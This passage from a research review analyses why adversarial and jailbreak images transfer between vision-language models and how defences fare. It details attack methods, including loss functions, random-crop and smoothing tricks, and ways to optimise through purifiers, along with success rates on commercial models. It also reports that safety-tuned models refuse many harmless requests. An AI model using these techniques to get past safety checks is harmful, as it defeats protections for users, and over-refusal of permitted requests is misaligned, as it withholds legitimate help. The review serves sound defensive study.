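where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The attack keeps its full strength only if $Q$ leaves the direction of the readout unchanged.

For a random rotation, $Qw$ points in a random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average square is $1/H$. The average of $R$ itself is zero, because the attack is as likely to reduce the output as to raise it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

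$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With $H = 4{,}096$, the vector length of many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012. An attacker would need a change about 80 times as large to do the same harm, and half the time it would work in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues also prove that $|R|$ reaches a value $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$, so the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion.

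This explanation fits the soft prompt results well. Fine-tuning barely changes a model's internal vectors, so $Q$ is close to the identity matrix and the attack still works on the fine-tuned model. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates, so a soft prompt made for one should not work on the other. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but the additional differences are unlikely to help a soft prompt transfer.

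The proof is less informative about attacks on inputs, because it assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, including adversarial ones. Transfer follows immediately from that assumption, so the proof does not show whether real models share weaknesses. Two real models may agree on almost all ordinary inputs and still respond differently to one that an optimiser has pushed into an unusual region.

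### Pixels are inputs too

Gupta and colleagues tested their account on small image classifiers. They trained ten copies of ResNet18 from different random starts and looked for a single change that would move pictures from one class to another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the attacked ones. Changes to the internal vectors mostly failed to transfer, even when the attack targeted up to seven copies at once. Some changes made in the first layer had a partial effect on other copies, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much there.

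The same result poses a problem for the paper's account of VLMs. In the classifier experiment, pixels are data, and attacks on them transfer. An attacker who uploads a picture to a VLM also changes only pixels, and every VLM receives the same picture. This is a data-space attack by the paper's definition, but its account works only if the attack behaves like a representation-space attack.

Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for a VLM, while an image acts more like a disturbance of the model's activations, "akin to a Neuralink implant in a human brain". The derivation doesn't support this analogy, although the analogy has some appeal for adapter-based models, because developers add the encoder and the projector to a language model that already works.

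Let $\phi(x)$ be the vectors that the encoder and projector compute from a picture, and let the language model take the place of the readout. Suppose that a second VLM computes the same function in rotated coordinates. Its projector then turns the altered picture into $Q^{-1}\phi(x + \delta)$, which is in the coordinates that its language model uses, so the attack transfers whatever $Q$ is. The rotation would cause trouble only if someone inserted vectors from the first VLM's projector directly into the second VLM's language model, which doesn't happen when an attacker uploads a picture.

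Adversarial images must therefore fail to transfer for another reason. If the two VLMs computed the same function of the pixels, the images would work on both. They don't, so the VLMs must respond to them differently, even if they give similar answers about ordinary photographs. This is consistent with everything Schaeffer and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain why VLMs would differ more in this way than image classifiers do.

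Some of the contrast with classifiers may come from comparing attacks with different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen label. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks on classifiers under the same conditions. They built most of the attacks on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for four of these attacks on ResNet-50 and two other networks, VGG-16 and ViT.

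| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, basic method (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Untargeted, stronger method (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Targeted, weaker method (SU) | 100% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Targeted, stronger method (L2T) | 100% | 80.5% | 41.5% |

The basic method is close to the PGD attacks researchers used on VLMs. Even when any wrong label counted as success, it rarely worked on ViT, whose architecture differs most from ResNet-50's. Results for the weaker targeted attack are even closer to those for VLMs, since it always worked on the attacked model and almost never on others. Classifiers have no language model for the pixels to disturb, so this pattern can arise without anything like an implant.

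A jailbreak image must make a model begin a long and specific kind of answer to many requests, which is harder than making a classifier choose one label from a list. A search that overfits to one classifier might overfit even more to one VLM. If the harder task and this overfitting explain why the images fail to transfer, better search methods should help, as they did for classifiers. Gupta and colleagues' account predicts that better methods will help little unless the models' internal vectors also become more alike. The stronger methods in the table suggest that failure to transfer is not a fixed property of an attack, though we can't assume that VLMs will follow classifiers.

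Text suffixes may have transferred better than images because they can contain only tokens that appeared in the language models' training data. Models trained on similar text have probably learned to respond to those tokens in similar ways. An optimised image can produce combinations of vectors that didn't occur in any VLM's training, so training hasn't pushed different models to respond to them similarly. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, since the suffixes' goal was just as demanding as the images'.

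### What happens after the projector

To find where the differences arise, Gupta and colleagues also gave pairs of VLMs the same 100 small photographs and compared their vectors at several points inside the models. Just after the projector, no pair had similar vectors by cosine similarity. By the last layer of the language model, the vectors were highly similar in VLMs that shared a language model.

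Gupta and colleagues then took the vectors that a projector had computed from a picture and optimised them directly against the language model, without changing any pixels. These attacks, which they call latent images, did transfer to other VLMs. They conclude that the language models are similar enough for attacks to transfer, but that the projector prevents ordinary adversarial images from doing so.

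A latent image, however, is a set of vectors rather than a picture. The attacker inserts it after the encoder and projector, much like a soft prompt, so nobody could carry out the attack by uploading a file. The projector can produce only some of the possible vectors, and the study doesn't show that any picture produces the ones that worked. Even if a picture did produce them in one VLM, another VLM's projector would turn it into different vectors. The experiment therefore doesn't provide an image attack that transfers.

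The paper's summary of this result is also hard to reconcile with its measurements. According to the abstract, representation-space attacks can transfer when the models are sufficiently aligned "in post-projector space", but the researchers found no pair of models that were similar in that space. A simpler reading is that the similarity of the projectors' outputs doesn't matter for latent images, because the attack bypasses the projectors. Transfer should depend only on whether the receiving language models respond to the same vectors in the same way, as the fine-tuned Llama models did with soft prompts. If so, latent images should work best between VLMs with related language models.

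On this reading, the experiment still helps to locate the problem. If the same vectors jailbreak two language models but the same pixels do not, the encoders and projectors must be turning those pixels into vectors with different effects. The failure of images to transfer between models trained in one stage and in two stages also points towards the projector. In both cases, the image is still an input rather than a change to the model's internals. Both results suggest that separately trained projectors can turn photographs into vectors with similar effects but turn the odd patterns that an optimiser finds into vectors with different effects.

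A more direct experiment would freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train two projectors from different random starts. Researchers could build an adversarial image with one projector and test it with the other. They could also use ordinary photographs to learn a matrix that converts one projector's outputs into the other's, then check whether it works for the adversarial image. If the matrix worked for photographs but not for the adversarial image, the projectors would agree only on normal inputs. If it worked for both, the projectors would differ mainly in their coordinates, and a failure to transfer would have to come from the frozen language model's sensitivity to those coordinates.

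Gupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that models become more alike internally as they get larger. If that extends to projectors, adversarial images might transfer better between newer models than between the small ones of 2024, but Gupta and colleagues did not test the effect of size. They also studied only adapter-based VLMs, so their suggestion that images made for Chameleon failed to transfer for the same reason is a conjecture.

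Gupta and colleagues also note that other researchers had made images that transferred between VLMs, but with different aims or methods. Some of those images carried a readable meaning, some only made the output more toxic in general, and some were made to produce a single response rather than to work with many requests. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear which of these differences matters most for transfer.

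## What makes some adversarial images work across models?

Whether an adversarial image transfers depends largely on the attacker's goal. An attacker might alter a photograph of a duck so that a model describes a plate of food. The model still describes the picture as usual but gets the content wrong. Another attacker might want an image that carries a hidden instruction or jailbreaks the model. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed on nearly all unseen models. Images that only change what a model recognises had some success on a commercial model as early as 2023, and since 2025 their success rates on some commercial models have passed 90%.

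### Changing what a model recognises

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which later studies use as a baseline for comparison. The attacker chooses a source picture and a target picture, then alters the source until its vectors in three versions of CLIP resemble those of the target. At each step, M-Attack compares only a random crop of the altered picture with the target, so the target's content has to appear in many overlapping parts of the altered picture. The search uses no language model. Li and colleagues report that an earlier attack, SSA-CWA, succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard in 2023.

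The researchers measured success by having the attacked model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 8/255 the rates were 82%, 46% and 5%, and at 4/255 they were 26%, 11% and 1%. Models that reason before answering were no more resistant. OpenAI's o1, for example, gave the target's content 94% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning doesn't help because it takes place in text, after similar vision components have processed the picture.

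A similarity of 0.3 is a loose standard. The researchers also assigned several keywords to each target picture and counted how many GPT-4o's description matched. The description matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures and all of them for only 13%. At least 13 of the 95 successes therefore matched no keyword.

Three studies from 2026 tried to improve on M-Attack:

- Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, present MPCAttack. It adds a small VLM and the vision encoder DINOv2 as surrogates, and also pushes the altered picture away from its original content.
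- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, present PRAF-Attack. It also matches vectors from the encoders' middle layers, starting with a coarse version of the target and gradually adding detail.
- Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, present VISTA. It covers parts of the picture, observes how another VLM's answers change, and concentrates the alterations where they matter most.

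All three groups reran M-Attack with the same budget of 16/255. The table shows M-Attack's success rate before each arrow and the rate for the study's own attack after it.

| Study | Similarity required | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (MPCAttack) | 0.5 | GPT-5: 67.6% → 88.0% | Gemini 2.0: 49.2% → 78.9% | Claude 3.5: 3.5% → 8.2% |
| Wang and colleagues (PRAF-Attack) | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 23.0% → 60.8% | Gemini 3.1: 27.9% → 70.2% | Claude 4.7: 52.7% → 76.5% |
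| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (VISTA, without querying the target) | 0.3 | GPT-5: 96% → 93% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% → 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9% → 64% |

Newer models are not reliably safer. MPCAttack succeeded 88.0% of the time on GPT-5 but 38.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 in the PRAF-Attack study, which used the same similarity threshold. On Anthropic's models, however, its success rate rose from 8.2% on Claude 3.5 to 72.4% on Claude 4.7.

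The studies agree that these attacks transfer, but not on how well. For M-Attack on Claude 4.6, Wang and colleagues report 44.2%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite using an easier threshold. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. The two groups may have used different versions of Claude 4.6, and they asked the model for different kinds of description. Wang and colleagues asked for one short sentence, which may name only the main subject and so match the target more easily.

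Measured success also depends on the reference text. MPCAttack reports that success on GPT-5 fell from 88.0% to 24.8% when the models' descriptions were compared with human-written captions, on a different set of photographs. The paper suggests that each caption covers only some aspects of a picture. The automatic scoring itself seems sound, since human judges agreed with it on 93.7% of 300 samples in the VISTA study.

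An attacker can also settle for any wrong description. By this measure, MPCAttack succeeded 99.2% of the time on GPT-5 and 66.7% on Claude 3.5. But an older attack that almost never produced its target description also scored 36.1% on Claude 3.5, so some of these successes may reflect ordinary variation between descriptions. Comparing two descriptions of the same unaltered picture would have provided the missing baseline.

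Attacks on recognition can be universal too. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that steers many pictures towards one chosen target on commercial models.

### Why shared concepts would help

VLMs from different developers learn from different data, but they all have to recognise dogs, cakes and bicycles. Li and colleagues therefore expect them to share some visual concepts, and expect an alteration that carries such a concept to transfer. If an altered photograph of a duck has nearly the same encoder vectors as an ordinary photograph of food, any projector trained on ordinary photographs should treat it as food. The transfer experiments suggest that jailbreak images depend on unusual vectors, which would mean they lack this advantage.

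The best evidence comes from M-Attack's random crops. Comparing whole pictures instead of crops gave the closest match to the target on the surrogates, but the lowest success on commercial models. A close match can evidently depend on details that only the surrogates respond to. Failed perturbations from earlier attacks looked much like uniform noise, and the commercial models sometimes described the resulting pictures as blurry or abstract.

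Shared technology could also explain some of this. Leaving out CLIP weakened MPCAttack more than leaving out either of the other surrogates. Commercial models may use encoders trained in a similar way to CLIP, in which case the attack would transfer because the networks are related rather than because it exploits concepts that any vision system must learn. Outsiders can't check this because the developers keep their encoders private.

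Models also differ in which parts of a picture they rely on. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show that ten vision encoders attend to quite different regions of the same image. One version of VISTA queries the target model itself, 121 times per picture. When the search for important regions was removed from this version, its success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

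Adversarial images mostly transfer the gist of a picture across models. VISTA's pictures made GPT-5 mention at least one of three target keywords 88% of the time, but all three only 19% of the time. A description can leave out the colour of a plate and still count as a success, whereas an instruction may change completely if one word is missing. This makes it doubtful that an attacker could hide a written command by making the model recognise a picture of it, although none of these studies tried this.

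### Why jailbreak images overfit

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) examined why jailbreak images built on LLaVA-1.5-7B transfer poorly to other models. The images had almost zero loss, but only within a very small region. Shifting the pixels in the worst direction by 3% of their range, about 8 steps out of 255, broke the attack, as did a tiny change to the model's weights. A different VLM has entirely different weights, so an attack this fragile is unlikely to work on it.

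The researchers also removed bands of detail from the images, ranging from broad shapes to fine texture. Partway through the search, the attack depended mainly on broad shapes, which carry most of a picture's meaning. As the search went on, it depended increasingly on fine texture, until removing just one of the finest bands made it fail. This may explain why tens of thousands of extra steps did not help Schaeffer and colleagues' images transfer.

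FORCE steers the search towards less fragile images and weakens fine texture that has too much influence. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, it raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 35.2% with ordinary PGD to 43.8%, and on Idefics3 from 29.8% to 36.0%. On InstructBLIP the gain was only about two percentage points. The average query counts imply a limit of around 100 attempts per request, so any single attempt was probably much less likely to succeed.

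Avoiding fragile solutions also helps against image classifiers. In a benchmark of classifier attacks, Wang and colleagues compared a standard method with a version that also uses gradients at nearby images. For attacks built on ResNet-50, the second version raised the untargeted success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%.

### UltraBreak

Cui and colleagues tried to overcome this overfitting with UltraBreak, a universal jailbreak image optimised on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B. During the search they repeatedly shifted, rotated and resized the image, so that a pattern that works only with particular pixels in particular places would fail. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes over fine texture.

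Their other change concerns the target reply. The usual loss rewards only the exact words the attacker has chosen. Suppose that the target word is "sofa" and the model gives it a probability of 1%. The loss is 4.6 whether the model prefers "couch" or "Tuesday". UltraBreak instead averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and compares this average with the target:

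$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\cos(\mu_t, e^*_t)\big), \qquad \mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,e_v.$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, $e_v$ is its embedding, and $T$ is the length of the target reply. "Couch" now scores better than "Tuesday" if its embedding is closer to that of "sofa".

The target $e^*_t$ is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of the current target word and the words after it. The loss therefore rewards words from later in the reply as well as words with a similar meaning. When the researchers spread the weights too widely, the model's most likely first token became a comma, which appears later in the target reply but does not help the jailbreak.

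The table compares UltraBreak with the same models' rate of compliance without an attack.

| Models | Requests | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unseen open models | SafeBench | 40.57% | 71.05% |
| Five unseen open models | AdvBench | 5.96% | 52.19% |
| Five unseen open models | MM-SafetyBench | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| Three small commercial models | Selection | 20.00% | 32.26% |
| GPT-5 | Selection | 24% | 26% |
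| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Selection | 30% | 20% |

The AdvBench result is the most convincing for the open models, because they refused nearly all those requests without the attack. Older methods failed in the same tests. On AdvBench, universal images made with Qi and colleagues' method averaged 5.61%, and Wang and colleagues' joint image-and-text attack averaged 5.19%, both slightly below the rate with no attack.

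The commercial models were GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so UltraBreak's lead on each is five to seven successes. Because it led on all three, the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests, partly for ethical reasons, so the result may not hold for those.

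### How much comes from the text?

UltraBreak also rewords the typed request to encourage compliance. To separate the effects, Cui and colleagues removed parts of the attack and tested what remained on the surrogate and four other open models. The table gives the average success rates.

| Version | Surrogate, SafeBench | Four other models, SafeBench | Surrogate, AdvBench | Four other models, AdvBench |
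|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded text without the image | 15.9% | 40.8% | 10.2% | 26.0% |
| Image without movement or smoothing | 89.8% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
| Image with an exact-word target | 72.4% | 55.8% | 57.7% | 40.2% |
| Full attack | 81.6% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

(The paper gives 25.48% for the text-only average on AdvBench, but the four individual rates average 26.0%.)

Without any attack, the four other models complied with 40.9% of the SafeBench requests and 6.3% of the AdvBench requests. The new wording therefore accounts for none of the average gain on SafeBench and about 20 of the 51 points gained on AdvBench. Nearly all of those 20 points come from LLaVA-1.6, where the wording alone raised success from 21% to 91%. Adding the image made little difference on that model, so its high success rate is not evidence that the image transfers.

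On the other three models, adding the image raised average success by about 42 points on both collections. This is good evidence that the image itself transfers. A stronger control would pair the same wording with an ordinary picture, because even a blank picture can change how often a model refuses.

The constraints on the image and the looser target both matter for transfer. On SafeBench, removing movement and smoothing raised success on the surrogate but lowered it on other models, as we would expect if the search overfits to the surrogate. On AdvBench, success fell on the surrogate too, but much less than on the other models.

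### Letter-like shapes

The unconstrained image looked like noise. When Cui and colleagues moved it around during the search, letter-like shapes appeared, and smoothing made them clearer. Recognisable letters had also appeared in Bailey and colleagues' moving patches. Cui and colleagues argue that VLMs from different developers all learn to read text in pictures, so they can all use letter-like patterns as a signal.

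If this is right, jailbreak images transfer for much the same reason as images that change what a model recognises. Both come close to something that many models have learned to interpret. UltraBreak would then partly reproduce the typographic attack. FigStep, which writes the request legibly in the image, averaged 66.5% on the same five models and SafeBench requests, compared with UltraBreak's 71.1%, and scored higher on two of the models. It needs a new image for every request, whereas UltraBreak uses one image for all of them.

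But the letters may be a by-product of the constraints. Moving and smoothing an image favours bold strokes, which can look like letters whether or not a model reads them. The ablation shows that the constraints improve transfer, but it doesn't show that the letters contribute.

Researchers could test whether the image transfers because models read it by adding random mirror reversals to the movements during the search. Few words are readable in both directions, so if reading is the cause, the reversals should weaken transfer much more than an equally strong change that leaves writing readable. Researchers could also ask each target model to transcribe the image and check whether the attack works better on models that report similar words. They could then type those words in an ordinary font. If the typed version worked equally well, the optimised strokes would add little beyond the writing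 itself.

### Results on current models

UltraBreak has shown no useful effect on frontier models. GPT-5's results with and without the attack differed by about one request, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often when attacked. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the size of their surrogate. In their smaller tests, the attack generally transferred better from larger surrogates and worse to larger targets. But frontier models also differ from small open ones in their safety training, so a larger surrogate might not be enough. No independent group appears to have repeated the UltraBreak experiments.

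Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates for a newer attack in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. The attack starts with two images that jailbreak a surrogate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and searches for a curved path between them along which every image works. On the surrogate, all 21 images along one such path succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line between the same endpoints. Successful images therefore need not be isolated, so the attacker has many candidates to choose from. The attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep.

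Zhang and colleagues guide the search with small classifiers trained on the target model's responses to other jailbreak images. The attacker therefore has to query the target first, so this isn't simply an image transferring to an unseen model. On the two commercial models, they also compare their attack with FigStep rather than with the same requests typed normally. On GPT-5.6, some of the highest success rates were for financial advice and legal opinions. Cui and colleagues had excluded both subjects from SafeBench because models may differ in whether they classify such answers as harmful, which can make success rates misleadingly high.

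Zhang and colleagues also reran FORCE with Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate. It succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% on Gemma-3-12B, where typed requests had succeeded only about 5% of the time. These rates suggest much better transfer than Lin and colleagues found. However, FORCE did slightly better on Gemma than on the surrogate (72.5%), which is unusual enough to need replication, preferably with an unoptimised picture as a control.

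## Do defences built for text also stop adversarial images?

A developer can defend a model by checking inputs before the model receives them, cleaning the image, training the model to refuse, or checking its reply. Adversarial images work through either readable text or optimised pixels, and many of these defences handle one much better than the other.

### Filters and transcription

Messages often pass first through a text filter that looks for injected instructions or rejects improbable sequences of tokens. Jica and colleagues point out that these filters don't examine the pixels of an accompanying picture, so they stop neither instructions drawn in the picture nor optimised patterns. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, security researchers at the browser maker Brave got past text-based filters with nearly invisible commands in screenshots.

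The obvious way to apply a text filter to images is to transcribe any writing in the picture and filter the transcript. This should catch a clearly written request, but it can fail if the model reads faint writing that the transcription program misses, or if the words look harmless until the model decodes them, as in a visual cipher. An optimised pattern usually contains no text to transcribe, so the filter doesn't stop it from reaching the model.

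A stricter system would withhold the picture and give the language model only a written description, so optimised pixels could no longer act on the language model directly. However, the program that writes the description is often a VLM itself, and attacks such as M-Attack can make VLMs describe the wrong thing. The user also loses any detail that the description omits. *SafePTR* (Chen, 2025) reports that defences based on image-to-text translation, safety prompts or multimodal safety tuning remain vulnerable to text-driven jailbreaks and often refuse too much.

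### Cleaning the picture

Adding noise to an image, compressing it or smoothing it can break a fine optimised pattern, but a person or a model can usually still read any text in the image. Bailey and colleagues found that noise and JPEG compression weakened some adversarial images, but they had not trained those images to survive such treatment.

An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the search. If $T$ is the cleaning step and $M$ the model, the attacker looks for pixels $x$ that solve

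$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathcal{L}(M(T(x)))\big].$$

The average over $T$ matters when the cleaning is random. The attacker draws the noise many times and follows the average gradient, which favours patterns that survive most draws. JPEG compression includes a rounding step with no useful gradient, but an attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation during the search, as Rando and colleagues did with Chameleon's image tokeniser.

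Purifiers such as DiffPure are harder to attack in this way because they run an image-generating model many times. But *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists a method from the literature on image classifiers that computes the gradient through a purifier one segment at a time. A test with images made before the purifier was in place therefore measures only how well it handles attackers who haven't prepared for it.

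Certified guarantees, such as the radii described earlier, hold against any attack, but only for small changes. The earlier formula for images gives a certified radius of about 1.16 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model gives its preferred answer for 99% of noisy copies of the picture. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 12.2, more than ten times as far. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the picture alters each value by less than 1/255, and the noise needed to certify it would hide much of a photograph.

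The guarantee also covers only a choice from a fixed list, such as whether to refuse, and not the wording of a free reply. It ensures only that the model makes the same choice as it would for the original picture, so it gives no protection if the original contains a written request that the model answers.

### Why text refusals misjudge pictures

If an attack gets through these checks, the model itself has to refuse. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) notes that VLMs typically inherit their refusals from a language model and receive little safety training with images, because harmful multimodal data is harder to collect. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful prompts less often in a multimodal format than as text, especially on medical subjects. On its other datasets, the models often failed to refuse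 even the text versions.

D'Incà and colleagues studied how refusal learned from text applies to pictures. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text requests it refused, subtracted the average for requests it accepted, and called the difference the refusal direction. The more a new input's vector points along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. They then strengthened that part of the vector in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. In most layers, this made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so some of what they learned about refusal from text carries over to pictures.

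It also made them refuse many harmless pictures, with the rate reaching 96.4% at one layer of Gemma 3. The vectors for pictures share a large component unrelated to safety, and in Gemma 3 this component points along the refusal direction. Suppose it adds 5 units for every picture, while harmful content adds 0.5 and harmless content subtracts 0.5. The totals are 5.5 and 4.5. Both are well above the boundary learned on text, which is near zero, so both count as refusals.

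D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared component from randomly coloured pictures with no content. After they subtracted it, harmful and harmless pictures separated much better. This fits the earlier result that even a blank picture made some models refuse more harmless questions. The shared component explains why a boundary learned on text sorts pictures badly. But because it pushes towards refusal, it does not by itself explain why harmful pictures get through. The analysis also used ordinary pictures, whereas an attacker with the weights could optimise an image to move its vector away from the refusal direction.

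### Safety data in text, in images or in both

Collecting harmful text is easier than collecting harmful pictures, so several groups have asked whether training on text is enough. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) argued that it might be, because everything a VLM processes passes through its language model. It examined unlearning, which trains a model not to give harmful answers while trying to preserve its other abilities.

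In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning carries over between text prompts and image-and-text prompts in three older VLMs. For the unlearning, they trained one copy of each model on harmful text and another on harmful image-and-text prompts, then attacked each copy with the other kind of input. They also tested the text-trained copies on 90 new pictures of harmful writing in 11 styles. In each cell, the first figure is the share of replies without a refusal phrase, and the second is the share that the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 rated unsafe.

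| Training data | Test | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | FigStep pictures | Both below 5% | Both below 5% | Both below 5% |
| Images | Typed requests | 40.3% / 13.9% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 31.9% / 9.7% |
| Text | New pictures of writing | 69.2% / 16.3% | 57.7% / 19.2% | 64.4% / 39.4% |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers well from text to images but less well from images to text. But FigStep also consists of pictures of writing, so the first and last rows test the same kind of attack in different styles. Text training evidently worked much better against one style than against a wider mixture. None of these tests used optimised pixels.

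The true rates probably lie between the two figures in each cell. The first figure includes broken or meaningless replies as successes. The second is too low because, after unlearning, Llama Guard missed 74% of the replies that human judges considered unsafe.

Balaji and colleagues also propose CrossInf, which limits unlearning to the parts of the language model that most affect the other kind of input. They report that, on the new pictures of writing, it reduced Llama Guard's rate to zero on all three models and cut the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 57.7% to 13.5% on InstructBLIP, using the setting that did best on this test. With the setting they used for InstructBLIP in their main experiments, that share rose to 63.5%.

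Unlearning can also damage a model's ordinary abilities. After image unlearning, IDEFICS's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, though the other two models lost almost no accuracy.

The alternative is to train on harmful requests that combine images and text. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA models fine-tuned on VLGuard, which pairs such requests with refusals and also includes harmless examples. They measured how often attacks succeeded on VLGuard's harmful requests, and how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests from VLGuard and another collection, SPA-VL.

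| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded | Harmless requests refused, VLGuard | Harmless requests refused, SPA-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 68.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 18.1% |

The rewording simply made harmful requests begin with the same word as more than 80% of the harmless training questions. The model had learned to treat that word as a sign of safety, and at least one of three versions succeeded 55% of the time. Other rewordings remained ineffective, so the extra attempts don't explain the result. Another opening word occurred only in harmful training requests, and starting harmless requests with it made the model refuse 91.8% of them. Adding pictures to the training data therefore doesn't ensure that the model learns to judge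 them, because it may rely on the wording of the requests instead.

RMU, an unlearning method, scrambles the model's internal vectors for harmful inputs instead of teaching it to refuse. It avoided most of these problems while lowering accuracy on ordinary questions by one or two points. But about 94% of the model's replies to harmful requests were irrelevant rather than refusals, which would confuse a user who had asked in good faith.

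Newer models can also wrongly refuse many requests after safety fine-tuning. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) cite results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MOSSBench, a test of oversensitivity. The model refused 21% of the test's harmless requests before fine-tuning, 95% after fine-tuning on VLGuard, and 64% after fine-tuning on Think-in-Safety, another safety dataset.

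Their own experiments show that whether a model refuses can depend on the form of the task. They gave five models the same picture and harmful question, and asked for either a written answer or a location in the picture, marked with a point or box. Agents use such coordinates to decide where to click. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% of requests about causing physical harm when the answer was in words, but 39.6% when it was a location. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with different kinds of safety data. The first two columns of numbers give refusals on one set of harmful requests, and the last gives refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench.

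| Safety data added | Refused to mark a location | Refused to answer in words | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Written answers only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Marked locations only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

Training on written answers made the model even less likely to refuse when it had to mark a location. Training on locations improved both kinds of refusal, but the model then wrongly rejected more than half of the MOSSBench requests. Only training on both gave high refusal rates with moderate over-refusal. Every request included a picture, so the experiment compared forms of output, not image attacks with text attacks. It does show that a model trained to refuse in one form of output may not refuse in another.

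### Training against the worst vectors

The methods described so far train on particular texts and pictures. A more general approach is to train the language model against the worst vectors it could receive, whatever input might produce them. SafeMLLM, introduced in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), does this by alternating between attacking the model and retraining it.

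In the attack step, SafeMLLM places freely adjustable vectors $P^h$ before a harmful request $x$, where an image would go, and $P^t$ after it, where a text suffix would go. Gradient descent makes an agreeing reply $c$ more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to a refusal $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\log p(c \mid P^h, x, P^t) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p(c \mid P^h, x, P^t)}{p(r \mid P^h, x, P^t)}\right).$$

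Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. In the training step, the vectors stay fixed and the two replies swap places, so the model learns to prefer the refusal. The model also trains on harmless questions about pictures so that it doesn't refuse everything.

Adversarial training on embedding vectors could protect against both text and image attacks because word embeddings and image tokens are points in the same space. A model that refused for every sequence of vectors of a given length would also refuse for every text and image of that length. Actual training gives weaker protection because it covers only the vectors that gradient descent finds, in a limited number of positions.

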